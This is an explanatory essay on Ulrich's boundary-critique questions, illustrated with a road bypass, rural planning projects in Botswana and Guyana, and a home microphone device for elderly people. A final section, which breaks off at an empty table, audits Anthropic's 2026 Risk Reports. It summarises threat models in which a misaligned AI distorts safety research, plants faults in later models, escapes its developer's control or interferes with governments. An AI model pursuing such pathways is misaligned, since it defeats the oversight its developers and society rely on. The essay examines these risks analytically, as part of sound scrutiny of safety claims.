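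For the bypass, an auditor could start at any corner. Once the northern homes count, the noise of a lorry at three in the morning becomes a relevant fact. If readings on a similar road show that the noise would wake people, nine minutes may no longer seem worth it. If they show that a ridge would block the sound, the dispute about sleep may end. The auditor could also begin with a value, such as children being able to walk to school alone. That value brings the footpath inside the boundary, and the auditor then needs to count the children who use it.

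The triangle is about which facts are relevant. It doesn't make facts a matter of opinion, since the lorry is equally loud whether or not anyone cares about the people in bed. The triangle also doesn't include a rule for when to stop an audit. It is sensible to stop when another round no longer changes any answer that could affect the decision. If time runs out before then, the auditor should say which questions are still open.

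### Four uses of the questions

Ulrich names four uses, each with a guiding question. Only the first can do without an actual map.

| Use | Guiding question | What it might involve for the bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal mapping, or building a vision | "What is our vision?" | Residents and commuters describe the roads they want before discussing any route |
| Evaluation | "What is our assessment of the situation?" | The councillor compares the authority's plan with her own ideal map |
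| Reframing | "What other context might be relevant?" | Somebody treats the queue as a shortage of local jobs and answers all twelve questions again |
| Challenge | "Don't you claim too much?" | A resident asks why the authority calls the road good for the town when it has measured only driving time |

According to Ulrich and Reynolds, the uses become more demanding from top to bottom. Reframing demands more than finding fault because it has to produce another full set of answers. An audit of someone else's published claim is mainly an evaluation, but it becomes a challenge when the people who made the claim try to impose their assumptions or don't disclose them.

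A challenge can be a suggestion, a doubt, a contradiction or a "what if" question, such as "What if we counted bus drivers as experts?" The resident doesn't have to prove that bus drivers know better than engineers, because Ulrich thinks an openly subjective suggestion is enough if it shows everyone that the authority had a choice.

This makes challenges easy to raise, even for people who can't afford consultants. It could also let an opponent delay a good plan for years by asking one question after another. In the ought mode, the authority can partly protect itself by asking the challenger what the answer should be and who would be worse off under that answer.

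### What a finished audit establishes

The main result of an audit is a conditional statement. For the bypass, it might read, "The road is an improvement if commuters are the main beneficiaries, if time is the measure, and if the town may accept broken sleep on its northern edge." The conditions show what the claim depends on and for whom it is valid. Readers can accept the claim if they accept all three, or say which one they reject.

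The authority's original statement contained none of those conditions, so in Ulrich's terms it claimed too much. In a 2022 reply to readers, he described the essence of the method as "critical contextualization", a permanent effort to face how far one's views depend on their context and to limit one's claims accordingly.

An audit can't show that a claim is false. The authority may have hidden its boundary judgements and still be right that commuters will save nine minutes. Testing that claim requires traffic counts. The road may also be the best choice for the town as a whole. People have reason to ask for an explanation when an assumption is undisclosed, but the lack of disclosure isn't evidence that the assumption is bad.

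An audit also can't show that one boundary is correct. The councillor's ideal map is as selective as the authority's plan, and Ulrich says that boundary critique has "only critical validity". The number of differences between the maps doesn't measure how bad a plan is, because a plan with one serious gap, such as having no witness for people it will injure, may be worse than a plan with eight minor ones.

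Ulrich therefore leaves the choice to legitimate public processes. If the county council hears everybody and then votes for the commuters, the audit can't overrule that vote. But the councillors' voters might include thousands of commuters from elsewhere in the county and only a few hundred people on the northern edge. Deciding who gets a vote is a boundary judgement too, so a democratic vote doesn't remove the problem, though it gives the losers a known place to object and usually another chance to win.

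### The published record

The review by Hutcheson and colleagues is the best overview of how people have used the method. The 77 papers they kept from 111 search results are all peer-reviewed, but some discuss theory rather than apply the questions to a case. Education was the largest field of application, and there were several studies of agriculture, health, public services and technology. Researchers most often chose the method because some of the people concerned had much more power than others.

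Some teams used the questions for other purposes. One based 12 interviews with specialists in business software on them, then estimated how serious and how frequent the identified risks were. This may be a good way to collect expert opinion, but it doesn't include the views of the people affected.

Only 12 of the 77 papers state that they used action research, in which researchers work with the people in a situation to improve it and study what happens. According to the review, such work shows the method's usefulness best, because its success depends on whether anything changed for the better. Roelien Goede is an author of five of the 12 papers, so they represent fewer than 12 independent trials.

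The most ambitious of the 12 is a project on violence in society, which Pinzon-Salcedo and Torres-Cuello carried out over several years in Colombian schools. Members of a marginalised community helped design the intervention. The researchers used Ulrich's questions, along with other methods, to examine moral judgements that they might otherwise have taken for granted. According to the review, the intervention has affected more than a million people and spread beyond the schools.

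That figure is evidence that the project reached many people. It doesn't measure how much violence fell or show what would have happened without the questions. The researchers consider participation in the design fundamental to the project's success, but other methods can also involve people in design. The case shows at most that Ulrich's questions can be part of a large and apparently successful project.

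Luckett's South African study, which is not among the 12 studies, offers more direct evidence of influence because policymakers acted on its findings. But the policy change does not by itself show that students or lecturers benefited. Luckett's caution about power and control arose because the country's young democracy had a dominant influence on policy.

Judging by this record, the questions can probably change what people discuss and sometimes what they decide. There is much less evidence that they lead to better results. A stronger study would compare similar projects with and without the questions, and its designers would first have to decide what counts as a better result and for whom.

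### When powerful people refuse to argue

Midgley objects that the method fails once powerful people close the debate. This objection is hard to answer because it concerns how the method works. If the transport authority cancels its public meeting, refuses to publish its noise assessment and starts construction, the residents can still fill in all twelve rows, but they will have nobody to discuss them with. Midgley concludes that people who want emancipation must also be ready to campaign and take political action.

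Ulrich defines coercion differently, as structural conditions that give people unequal chances in an argument. Coercion in this sense is a matter of degree, and he regards it as normal in real debates. In *Beyond methodology choice* (2003), he argued that the aim of giving all parties an equal chance to argue follows from the requirements of discourse and doesn't depend on the practitioner's personal commitment. On this view, an authority that asks the town to accept its reasons has already given the town grounds to expect a hearing.

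The authority may ignore that expectation. In his 2022 replies, Ulrich accepts that some people listen only when ignoring others becomes costly, and that public shaming or other pressure may then be necessary. He still wants argument to come first and any pressure to have a democratic basis. This brings him close to Midgley in practice. But where powerful people have closed the debate, that democratic basis may be missing, and Midgley's objection still stands in those cases.

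Many cases are less extreme. An organisation may publish its reasons but have no duty to answer questions about them, and an outsider can then audit the documents without its cooperation. The risk of working this way, which Smith and Midgley describe in *Accommodation and critique*, is that when lone researchers put criticism ahead of accommodation, their proposals may fail because the people who would have to carry them out don't support them. Putting accommodation first makes some change more likely, but the change may be smaller because the more conservative parties have to agree to it. For example, a resident who audits the bypass alone may expose every weakness in the plan without stopping the road, while a neighbour who negotiates with the authority gets a four-metre noise barrier.

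## Two field cases in Botswana and Guyana

Martin Reynolds has tried working with Ulrich's questions both as a lone critic and alongside the people concerned. In 1996, as a doctoral student at the University of Manchester, he went to Botswana and used them to evaluate three rural planning projects. A decade later, he and Ulrich were part of a team in Guyana that wanted Indigenous villagers to use the questions themselves.

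### Three participatory projects in Botswana

From independence in 1966 until the late 1980s, Botswana's economy grew faster than that of any other developing country, mainly because of diamonds. But the country had one of the worst records for distributing its wealth. More than two thirds of its people lived in dry rural areas, where they depended on livestock, crops and wildlife. Government departments and foreign donors paid for many studies of how people used these resources. In *'Unfolding' natural resource-use information systems*, Reynolds (1998) asked why such studies had done so little to reduce poverty.

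In the 1990s the government and its donors began to make these studies participatory. The best-known technique was participatory rural appraisal, or PRA, in which villagers use maps, diagrams and group discussion to describe their own situation with a facilitator's help. All three projects that Reynolds evaluated were presented as participatory. The PRA Pilot Project trained government extension officers, who advise rural communities, to use PRA in villages. The Natural Resource Management Project supported schemes in which communities manage local resources. The Botswana Range Inventory and Monitoring Project, based in the Ministry of Agriculture, gathered information about grazing land.

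Reynolds wrote his ideal map first, mostly from background reading. As Ulrich and Reynolds describe it, the beneficiaries would be the rural poor, future generations and non-human nature. The people who share communal land would make the decisions and supply much of the expertise, with help from independent scientists. Anyone who lost from the arrangement could challenge it, including private landowners and the diamond industry, which competed for the same land. This fits Ulrich's aim of giving all parties an equal hearing, even powerful ones.

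A project manager could have replied that these were only a visiting student's ideals. Reynolds partly avoided this objection by connecting his ideals to four that people in Botswana often proclaimed: democracy, development, self-reliance and unity. In a separate report on a PRA exercise, he took his "ought" answers from the pilot project's stated objectives, which its managers could hardly reject as a standard. The national ideals are easier to dispute, because someone who thinks fenced ranches are the best use of the land could also appeal to "development".

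### How Reynolds gathered the answers

Reynolds did his fieldwork from January to May 1996 and from September 1996 to January 1997. He talked to 78 people connected with the three projects. He began each interview by asking about the person's main role, main concerns and main problems in carrying out that role, and went on to ask about the other people involved. He kept a separate journal for each project and updated his record of people's "is" and "ought" answers as he learned more.

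The two published accounts differ on how far Ulrich's questions shaped the interviews. According to Ulrich and Reynolds, Reynolds designed the interviews around the questions and adapted them to each person. But the 1998 article describes a first round based on a checklist from soft systems methodology. Like Ulrich's questions, that checklist derives from Churchman's nine conditions, so the two overlap. It includes worldview but has no category for the witness or for emancipation. Reynolds used all four sources of influence to organise the report he wrote between the two rounds. The study is therefore good evidence of how the questions can structure an evaluation, but weaker evidence of what people say when asked all twelve.

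Reynolds sent interim reports to the people he had interviewed and invited them to comment in their own words, since they didn't know the method's vocabulary. He opened each report by stating his role and his view of the main issues. He then presented a combined report at a University of Botswana seminar, where more than 50 people from the three projects could discuss it.

### What the projects counted as success

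The table compares part of the ideal map with what Reynolds found.

| | Who benefits most directly | Main measure of success | Use of rural people's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal map | The rural poor, future generations and non-human nature | Less rural poverty and natural resources in better condition | A main source of expertise |
| PRA Pilot Project | Extension officers, who learn to run village exercises | High participation and new self-help projects | Gathered in village exercises |
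| Natural Resource Management Project | Managers of community-based schemes | The number of such schemes | A check on professional judgement |
| Range Inventory and Monitoring Project | Policy advisers who want better-coordinated planning | Economic measures such as agricultural output | A check on surveys and remote sensing |

All three projects could have succeeded by their own measures without making any poor household better off, so measuring whether poverty had fallen would have required other figures. The projects may still have helped the poor, since an extension officer who learns to listen may give better advice, and a policy adviser with better data may recommend a better policy.

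Such a measure can seem reasonable to the people using it. Staff of the PRA Pilot Project counted participants and self-help projects because they wanted to overcome what many of them saw as passivity among rural people. Reynolds asked whether overcoming passivity would reduce poverty, and suggested that the poor might gain more from better access to resources and more control over them.

On control, he found that the government was promoting the fencing and privatisation of communal land while reducing its help for local development projects, so poor households depended increasingly on donors and on contracts with landowners. An extension officer could reasonably treat fencing as part of the decision environment, because no village exercise was likely to change national land policy. But the government, which was also responsible for the pilot, did control that policy, and it was asking villagers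 to become more self-reliant while its policy took away land they needed.

Participation served as the project's guarantor because supporters assumed that more participation would mean less poverty. Reynolds worried that this confidence was distracting people from a large body of evidence that rural poverty had been correlated with fencing policy since the mid-1970s. The correlation doesn't establish that the fences made people poor, but it gives planners a good reason to investigate, and they can't determine from attendance figures whether the fences were to blame.

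The legitimacy questions brought out the worldview behind these choices. Many of those involved believed that a generous government had made villagers passive through handouts and ready-made technology, and should now step back to allow "development from within". People who believe this will see participation as the solution, the number of participants as a sensible measure, and a cut in government help as part of the solution too. Someone who thinks the main problem is access to land will see the same policy as removing support from people who are also losing their pasture. Criticising only the use of participant numbers would have missed this disagreement.

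Handouts may still have weakened self-reliance in some villages, as many interviewees believed. Reynolds showed that the belief was influential, but interviews with officials and consultants can't establish whether it was true. Ulrich and Reynolds also admit that their summaries omit the creative work Reynolds had described to project staff, and so make the three projects look worse than the original reports did.

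Reynolds also watched a seven-day PRA exercise in one village. Each morning the extension officers showed the villagers large sheets summarising the previous day's work and invited their responses. Reynolds thought these sessions were among the liveliest and most useful of the week. But when the officers reviewed them afterwards, they were more troubled by having to alter their carefully made sheets than by the concerns the villagers had raised. This is one observer's impression of one exercise, but it is an example of participation that went well even though the villagers' concerns mattered little to the officers running it.

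### Who spoke for the rural poor

In his actual map, Reynolds matched the four social roles with four kinds of institution. Government departments were the immediate beneficiaries, donors the decision makers, consultants the experts, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) the witnesses. He chose his interviewees from these institutions. In his field notes, he recorded the assumption that government departments would represent the rural poor, and that NGOs would do so if the departments failed.

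The NGOs were weak witnesses. They claimed to speak for the poor and future generations, but they answered mainly to the government and donors. Officials and donors had set up some of the organisations supposed to represent rural people. Independent civic groups were scarce in the countryside, so villagers had few alternatives.

The evaluation had much the same gap. Reynolds learned from institutions that the poor lacked an independent witness, and then in effect became one himself. He had good reasons to raise the fencing policy on their behalf, but the study's design gave them little chance to correct him. Some villagers might have valued a landowner's wages more than access to the land, and others might have wanted the handouts back.

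Reynolds heard from people who disliked his conclusions. In January 1997 one of his interviewees, who had promoted PRA in Botswana for seven years, told him that without a sampling strategy his paper was "no more than your own personal opinion". The interviewee, who spoke for a project with $22 million in American funding, considered the paper unfit for public presentation and also complained to the director of Reynolds's institute. Reynolds answered that sampling is valuable when researchers can control the relevant factors, but that in other inquiries validity depends more on communication and dialogue. He also suspected that people were raising scientific objections in place of political ones.

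His suspicion may have been right, but it doesn't answer the objection. The objection is stronger when Reynolds reports that a belief was widespread, because that finding depends on how he chose the people he asked. He didn't need a sample to establish that a project measures success by counting participants. Neither published account describes any change that the three projects made because of the evaluation.

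### The questions in the hands of villagers and students

The Guyana project took place in the North Rupununi, a region of wetland, savanna and rainforest where the Makushi and Wapishana peoples live. *Using visual approaches with Indigenous communities* (Berardi, Mistry and colleagues, 2017) describes a long history of exclusion. In 1969 soldiers brutally put down an attempted uprising for greater autonomy. Laws written in English continued to determine who could use the region's natural resources, which effectively kept Indigenous people out of the decisions. From the 1990s, mining, logging and commercial fishing put more pressure on the land.

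ECOSENSUS (Electronic/Ecological Collaborative Sensemaking Support System) was an 18-month pilot project with a budget of £45,000. Its main task was to develop software that would let villagers and distant experts plan together. The team connected a program for making geographical maps to one for recording discussions as diagrams. According to an Open University project page, a user could click on a map symbol, such as a village, and open a discussion about that place. The team wanted to build Ulrich's questions into these discussions and rewrote them in plainer language. The decision-maker question, for example, became "Whom do we want to decide?"

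Berardi, Bachler and colleagues (2006) report in *The ECOSENSUS Project* that in early trials of the discussion software, villagers were drawing their own diagrams within 20 minutes of a demonstration. The villagers also suggested more familiar symbols, and the team agreed to replace the symbol for a decision, a hammer striking a block, with a handshake.

The boundary questions were harder. At first, participants understood them in very different ways. They did better once they used them for a particular purpose, and found it easiest to describe the future they wanted for the wetlands. The project's participants in Guyana included Makushi people, representatives of their organisations and university students. Ulrich and Reynolds give selected answers from 18 people who used the questions to voice concerns about land-use planning in the region. English was a second language for most of them.

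Their answers varied widely. When asked whom the planning should serve, one person said researchers, because they supply information to local communities and the world. Another said everyone. A third wanted to rank people by how much they depended on the Rupununi, and gave the example of a villager who uses its resources to pay for his children's schooling. The third answer was the most useful because, unlike "everyone", it offered a way to choose between competing interests.

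The answers about control differed clearly between "is" and "ought". One respondent said that project managers, and to some extent field researchers, were making the decisions, and that nobody was collecting data on water quality because the testing kit had broken. Another thought the North Rupununi District Development Board ought to decide. On knowledge, one respondent named an international conservation organisation as an actual source of expertise, while another wanted the planners to consult everybody. The respondents didn't need training in planning theory to identify whose decisions and knowledge counted.

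But a selection of answers shows only the range of opinion, not how many people held each view or whether villagers and students disagreed. Some respondents also seem to have judged the wetlands research project when the question was about land-use plans. The remark about the testing kit makes sense as a complaint about how researchers ran their fieldwork, but it has little bearing on who should control logging or fishing. Such confusion is especially likely when people answer unfamiliar questions in a second language.

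### Why few people answered the legitimacy questions

The three legitimacy questions received relatively few answers. Ulrich and Reynolds attribute this to culture, saying that legitimacy in Amerindian communities rests with the village elders, so people don't readily question it. Berardi and colleagues, writing after the first 12 months of the project, had described a different difficulty with the templates. Some community members were wary of openly identifying power struggles because of their history of ethnic cleansing and disempowerment.

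The wording may also have been a problem. Even the simplified version included a question about what "we" should do to "emancipate stakeholders from our premises and promises", which would puzzle many native English speakers.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If people defer to elders, the team could have included the elders in the conversation, although younger villagers might then have been even less willing to disagree. If people are afraid, they need privacy and some assurance about who will see their answers. If the wording is the problem, a Makushi speaker could help rewrite it. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, and more than one may be.

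In 2006 the team planned to make its templates subtler and less direct about power. This was considerate toward people who had good reason to be careful, but it risked removing the questions that might reveal who was excluding them.

### The team's own list of failures

Ulrich and Reynolds used the four sources of influence to review what had gone wrong in ECOSENSUS. Under motivation, they admitted that the project had a technocratic bias, because the team had promised its sponsor electronic tools before exploring what the intended users needed. The team's makeup may have contributed. It already had a member at the University of Guyana, but it planned to wait until the project's second phase to add three Amerindian members and three people from the historically more powerful coast.

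Under control, the team had underestimated the time, staff, local facilitation and internet access needed for a discussion between distant places. Under knowledge, they had little experience of using such software with marginalised groups, and found it hard to record conversations in a form everyone could follow. The project also ended before they had completed an online course meant to teach these skills.

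Under legitimacy, they noted that the questions were hard to raise at all, and that they had little opportunity to find out how the project affected third parties. Their example of a likely "victim" was conventional environmental planners, who might lose influence if villagers produced their own maps. By Ulrich's definition, the planners deserve a witness, but villagers who had no internet connection or couldn't take part in English seem to need one more urgently, and they don't appear on the list.

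Ulrich and Reynolds still believe the questions helped. They say the team's attention gradually moved from technical matters to whose views should inform the maps. But they got less involvement from Amerindian participants than they had hoped. They concluded that, for the time being, people would probably learn boundary critique better through study, practice and conversation than through software.

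The shift in attention towards villagers' views can't be credited to Ulrich's questions alone. Berardi and colleagues explain in their 2017 chapter that Indigenous leaders had asked for help with water quality in 1999, and that a larger research project followed from 2003 to 2005. Halfway through, the researchers argued about whether collecting ecological data was doing any good, then reduced the data collection and started a programme of community engagement. Several of them later worked on ECOSENSUS.

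### An expert's answers and the participants' answers

In Botswana, one trained person, Reynolds, applied the same ideal map to three projects and followed each answer to its consequences. He could therefore connect a measure such as attendance with national land policy, which an extension officer or a villager might never have had the time or the documents to do. He also revised his view of two of the projects after what he learned about the other. A study of this kind can show that a project's measures can't detect the improvement the project promises, but not that the people it is meant to help share the evaluator's idea of improvement.

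In Guyana, some of the people concerned could state that idea for themselves. Their answers show that people with no background in the method can use at least some of the questions, and where the questions stop working. The answers aren't an assessment of any land-use plan, which would also have required choosing a particular plan and drawing up its actual map.

The difference is greatest for legitimacy. Reynolds could write at length about it for the Botswana projects, while the respondents in Guyana had little to say about the legitimacy questions, though some of them belonged to the group those questions are meant to protect. An expert's full answers to these questions may therefore hide how hard it would be to get any answer from the people affected. Leaving the questions blank would be worse, since the planners would hear no objection at all. A reasonable compromise is for the expert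 to write provisional answers, say whose they are, and give the affected people a safe way to reject them.

Both studies also come from people with a stake in the method. Ulrich invented it, Reynolds built his doctoral research partly on it, and they wrote the main account of both cases together. Their frankness about ECOSENSUS makes the list of failures fairly credible, but their favourable judgements need more support because neither study had a comparison group.

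In the Botswana case, probably no one needed Ulrich's questions to become suspicious of participation. Reynolds cites Robert Tripp, who warned in 1989 that an emphasis on participation distracted attention from the goals and commitment of the institutions involved. He also cites Sarah White, who argued in 1996 that people should be suspicious of a supposedly participatory programme without any conflict. The twelve questions may have helped Reynolds connect this general worry with fencing, but another careful researcher might have made the same connection without them.

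A comparison would have been easier to arrange in Guyana. The team could have asked a similar group one open question, such as what worried them about the plans for the wetlands. If this group had also mentioned the broken testing kit and the development board, the twelve questions would have added little. If they had talked only about fish and roads, that would have been some evidence that the questions helped the original 18 people think about who was in charge.

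## A software team questions its own plan for a listening device

In Spain, a software researcher applied Ulrich's questions to a product from her own university, whereas in Botswana and Guyana the people who brought the questions had not made the plans under discussion. The product, HomeSound, was to be a network of microphones in the homes of frail elderly people, with software that could recognise the sound of an accident or detect a change in routine, which can be an early sign of dementia. Duboc, McCord and colleagues (2019) describe how the answers changed over six versions in *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice*, published in IEEE Software in January 2020.

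Alsina-Pagès, Navarro and colleagues had already explained why they wanted to build the device in *homeSound* (2017). They argued that hospitals and care homes were overfilled and expensive, and that microphones would let medical staff monitor patients at home at a reasonable cost. Their prototype identified 14 household sounds with 82 per cent accuracy. They thought people would find microphones less intrusive than cameras. To help protect privacy, a unit in the home would process the sound and send out only an encrypted code for each event, such as breaking glass.

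Becker (2023) retells the case in *Insolvent* under the name SoundCare and detects "a whiff of solutionism", meaning the engineers had a technology and were looking for a problem it could solve. Related software from the same university had already monitored road noise and endangered birds. But the problem was real, since more than a third of Spain's population is forecast to be over 65 by 2066, and many of those people will live alone.

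Leticia Duboc worked in requirements engineering, the part of software development that involves working out what a system should do, for whom, and how to tell whether it works. She knew the developers and had talked to charities, families and caretakers, but she had never used Ulrich's questions. Christoph Becker and Curtis McCord, two researchers from Toronto who knew the method, helped her review the answers, although only one took part in the first round. One worked closely with her, and the other kept more distance and was expected to be harder to please.

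The article follows the ideal map, so the answers describe what the team thought the project ought to be.

| Map | New source | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duboc's memory of earlier conversations | Elderly people are the main beneficiaries; the purpose is more independence, so that they can stay at home longer |
| 2 | Her notes from those conversations | Families become main beneficiaries too, with society and the health system as secondary ones; the purpose now includes families' peace of mind |
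| 3 | A social worker and a psychologist | New measures, such as social support and the caretaker's anxiety; more decision makers and sources of knowledge |
| 4 | A philosopher who works on ethics and privacy in technology projects | Autonomy becomes a primary aim; the general public becomes a desired expert |
| 5 | A specialist who audits the security of computer systems | Security skills, a list of risks, and a new guarantor |
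| 6 | Nobody new; the team rewrote its answers as a requirements document | Two broad aims become "unrealistic aims" |

### What the device would do for the person at home

In the first map, the team reasoned plausibly that if elderly people's well-being improved, they would make fewer distress calls to their caretakers, so a drop in calls could serve as assurance that the device was working. The team also planned to measure how many years people went on living alone at home.

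When Duboc and the Toronto researcher who had helped her draw this map reviewed it, they concluded that it came from her selective memory and probably represented the developers' views. They decided to bring in a third researcher to criticise the maps. Duboc had already spoken to families and charities, but their concerns had faded beside those of the developers. Going back to her notes brought the families in.

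In the second review, the team's questions were better than its answers. It asked whether "years at home" was a suitable measure of well-being, given that somebody can spend those years lonely and frightened. It also asked whether the aim should be independence or self-determination, and why so many of the people Duboc had spoken to trusted the technology blindly. The team decided that it needed people who knew more about old age.

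Becker remembers this as the point when the team had to face who would benefit. Comparing the stated purpose with the proposed measures showed that the device was more for caretakers than for the elderly, whose lives would change little. The original article puts this less strongly, listing both groups as main beneficiaries. A daughter who sleeps better because of the microphones has gained something worthwhile, but a family that installs them "for Mum" should probably know that they will benefit more than she will.

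The social worker and the psychologist then rejected the distress calls as a false guarantor, something that only appears to give assurance. Duboc and colleagues don't give the reasons, but some are easy to imagine. A woman who has fallen and can't reach the telephone makes no call. A lonely man who rings his son every evening may give up because nobody has time to talk, and the number of calls then goes down.

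The two specialists also said that the device would increase security rather than independence, because it couldn't meet people's physical and emotional needs. For example, it couldn't help anyone out of the bath or keep them company. This was a large correction, since the project's stated purpose had been independence, and it came from two interviews.

The philosopher went further and asked whether the device might *reduce* autonomy. An elderly person should have the right to decide when to get help, and a system that calls the family after every crash in the kitchen takes away part of that decision. Families might also come to rely on the alerts and visit less. Duboc and colleagues conclude that a carelessly designed device could do the opposite of what they intended, and that the project had to balance safety against self-determination. Nobody had observed this happening in a real home,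 but the exercise uncovered a risk that the developers' own view of the project had never led anyone to consider.

### The doubt about microphones

After the fourth map, the team realised it had thought more about how people would perceive the device than about whether it was secure. It had assumed security would be easy to fix later. The team then interviewed a security specialist, who doubted whether listening was the right approach, because a microphone in the house carries risks that no design can completely remove.

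The engineers could have pointed out that their system sends codes, not recordings. That is a good answer to somebody who worries about a company storing conversations on a distant server, but a weaker one for somebody who worries about an intruder taking over the unit in the living room, which still receives the raw sound.

The fifth map gained a list of risks, possible measures against them, and a recommendation to audit security during development. Duboc and colleagues don't report that the project considered giving up microphones. An objection to the whole idea had become a set of problems to manage. The team seems to have noticed this, because it next discussed whether risk assessment could lead people to overlook the moral justification for a project.

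The new guarantor in that map, the number of vulnerabilities that repeated security audits find, also deserves some suspicion. As with the distress calls, a low number is good news only if somebody would have raised the alarm when something was wrong, and a hurried auditor also finds few vulnerabilities. Even an excellent result would give assurance only about intruders, not about whether the person at home was better off.

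### Turning the answers into requirements

Software teams need a document that tells them what to build. Duboc's team carried its answers from the map into the sections of Volere, a common template for such documents. Ulrich's questions and requirements engineering both deal with goals and with the people who have a stake in a system. But requirements engineering also deals with features, qualities and constraints, which Ulrich's questions don't specify in any detail, so a developer can't write code from an answer like "autonomy is a primary aim".

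Having to be concrete improved the map. Two of the project's secondary purposes were to serve society by letting elderly people stay at home longer, and to reduce the burden on the social security system. When the team tried to write these down as things the device should achieve, it saw that they lay outside any scope it could justify. A sound detector might contribute to either aim, but the result would depend on many other things, so the team reclassified both as unrealistic aims in the sixth map. Cost had been one of the engineers' main arguments in 2017, and the team scaled it back while filling in a standard template, without any new critic taking part.

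Duboc and colleagues easily matched the twelve questions to parts of the template, but the issues they had uncovered by asking them were very different from those in a typical requirements document. The sample specification that comes with Volere concentrates on a system's features and has much less about the values of the people it involves or affects. A specification for HomeSound written in that style might have required the device to detect a fall quickly and reliably without addressing whether the person who had fallen could decline help.

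Becker finds a reason for this in the textbook by Volere's creators, James and Suzanne Robertson. They define stakeholders as people with an interest in the product or an effect on it, and remind the analyst to look for "the optimal value for the owner". That definition leaves out a neighbour who comes for coffee and doesn't know about the microphones. Analysts also commonly chart stakeholders by their influence over a project and their interest in it, which helps to keep the support of powerful people. Becker would replace interest with the expected effect on each person's well-being and give priority to those with the most at stake and the least influence, so the elderly person would come ahead of the company that sells the device.

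The comparison has limits, some of which the team admits. A sample specification is teaching material, so comparing it with months of work on a real project isn't quite fair. Nobody wrote a second HomeSound specification without Ulrich's questions either, and a thoughtful analyst might have interviewed a psychologist anyway. The best evidence that the questions mattered is Duboc's recollection, in an interview for Becker's book, that they led her to explore things she "would probably not have asked about". Becker also accepts that researchers in participatory design, who involve users in designing technology, would have found the team's discoveries obvious. The reply is that this team had little experience of participatory design, and the questions made the issue impossible to ignore.

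### The people who had not yet been asked

None of the six maps used interviews with elderly people, although Duboc and colleagues had begun to gather their views by the time they wrote the article. The people who would live with the microphones therefore influenced the answers less than a security auditor did.

Only people living with the device could legitimately approve of its effects on their lives, but the project lacked the resources to involve them fully. Becker calls this the dilemma of the witness. The team could withdraw or let professionals stand in for these people, and it chose to carry on cautiously. Becker compares this with an earlier study by Gerald Midgley and colleagues, which looked at housing services for older people. The sponsor of that study reserved an important meeting for its own managers, and some of the researchers attended as spokespeople for the residents. In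 both cases the stand-ins were probably better than no representation, though only the researchers had chosen them.

According to Becker, the HomeSound team eventually interviewed many more elderly people and caretakers. The book doesn't describe what these people wanted or which answers changed as a result, so the most important test of the six maps remains unpublished. There is also no report of the finished device in anyone's home, and in 2023 Becker was still discussing what would happen if it were developed further.

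This is also a single project evaluated by its own participants, who disagree slightly about how hard the method is to learn. The article recommends it as something software professionals can adopt quickly, without much study of social theory. Duboc later called the learning curve steep. She found the philosophy difficult, and the published cases did little to help her understand how Ulrich and Reynolds worked with the questions, although the method became easier once she started filling in the map. She also had two experts to guide her, which most software teams would not.

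The group has continued its work but has not repeated the experiment. McCord and Becker used the questions to challenge Sidewalk Toronto, a Google sister company's plan for a "smart" waterfront district, and argued that its planners had given residents too little say in the district's purpose. Becker and the Austrian researcher Doris Allhutter chaired the second Critical Requirements Engineering Workshop in 2021, a year after the first. In *Towards Ethics-Driven Requirements Engineering* (2025), another group, Pir Muhammad, Inayat and Knauss, applied the questions retrospectively to an automated-vehicle project and still found a lack of empirical studies. Six years after HomeSound, nobody seems to have compared requirements written with and without the questions.

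### What a developer can learn from the first map

HomeSound's first map is the most useful one for anyone planning to audit their own product. Duboc was asking what *ought* to be the case, had an expert helping her, and wanted to help elderly people, but her answers still reproduced the builders' view. The ought mode gave little protection because the ideals came from the same conversations as the plan.

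Before the team spoke to any outsiders, reflection raised the doubts about "years at home" and showed the team what kind of knowledge it lacked. But the team needed interviews with a social worker, a psychologist, a philosopher and a security specialist to learn that independence was the wrong word and that the distress calls proved nothing. The four interviews changed the purpose, the measures and the guarantor. They take little time by the standards of software development, so a developer who says there was no time for outsiders should have to explain why.

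The team still chose the outsiders and decided what to do with their advice. The security specialist came fourth because the team had assumed security was a minor matter, and by then much of the map depended on the idea of listening. If the specialist had come first, the team might have asked what besides listening could detect a fall.

A story from the 2020 workshop shows a related difficulty. A researcher recalled a meeting about a product's sustainability in which the chief executive did most of the talking. His arguments were valid and he covered several viewpoints, but the researcher would still have liked the people who held them to be there. An insider can describe other people's objections accurately and still decide when each one has been answered adequately.

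Duboc and colleagues published their sequence of maps, and any developer could do the same with very little effort. Readers can see that the team once regarded fewer distress calls as a sign of success, and who persuaded it otherwise. If the team had released only the sixth map, its answers would have looked carefully thought out from the start, and outsiders could not have known which ones anyone had objected to.

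## The safety argument to be audited, Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second on 14 August, so readers can compare the two. In the second, the company corrected a risk level it had given in the first. The August report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and covers events up to 15 July.

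Anthropic publishes Risk Reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The reports are supposed to explain how the models' abilities, the ways the models could cause harm and the company's safeguards fit together, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic already publishes a system card with each release, but that describes a single model, while a Risk Report covers everything the company does, including its use of models it never releases.

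In February Anthropic expected to publish an edition every three to six months, so the next should appear by February 2027. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, examined part of the August edition in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November. Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The August risk levels may therefore be out of date, but people can still question the argument behind them.

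### The threat models and their risk levels

A threat model is a described route by which an AI system could lead to serious harm. More than 60 pages of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) deal with the threat model "misalignment in high-stakes settings". If a company lets an AI model write most of its software and help test the next model, a model with aims of its own could use that access to make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which this might happen. Broadly, a model might distort safety research, plant faults that affect later models, escape its developer's control, or interfere with other AI companies and governments.

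The threat model for automated research and development (R&D) is mainly about speed. If AI systems did most of the research in important fields, including AI itself, technology could advance faster than societies could adapt. Whoever was ahead might gain a large military or economic advantage. If the AI systems also had dangerous goals, people could lose control of them.

The August report covers chemical and biological weapons in one chapter, while February's used two, but it still separates two dangers. People with few resources might use a model to produce a known kind of weapon, or a well-funded team might use a model to create a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's.

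| Threat model | Risk level in February 2026 | Risk level in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
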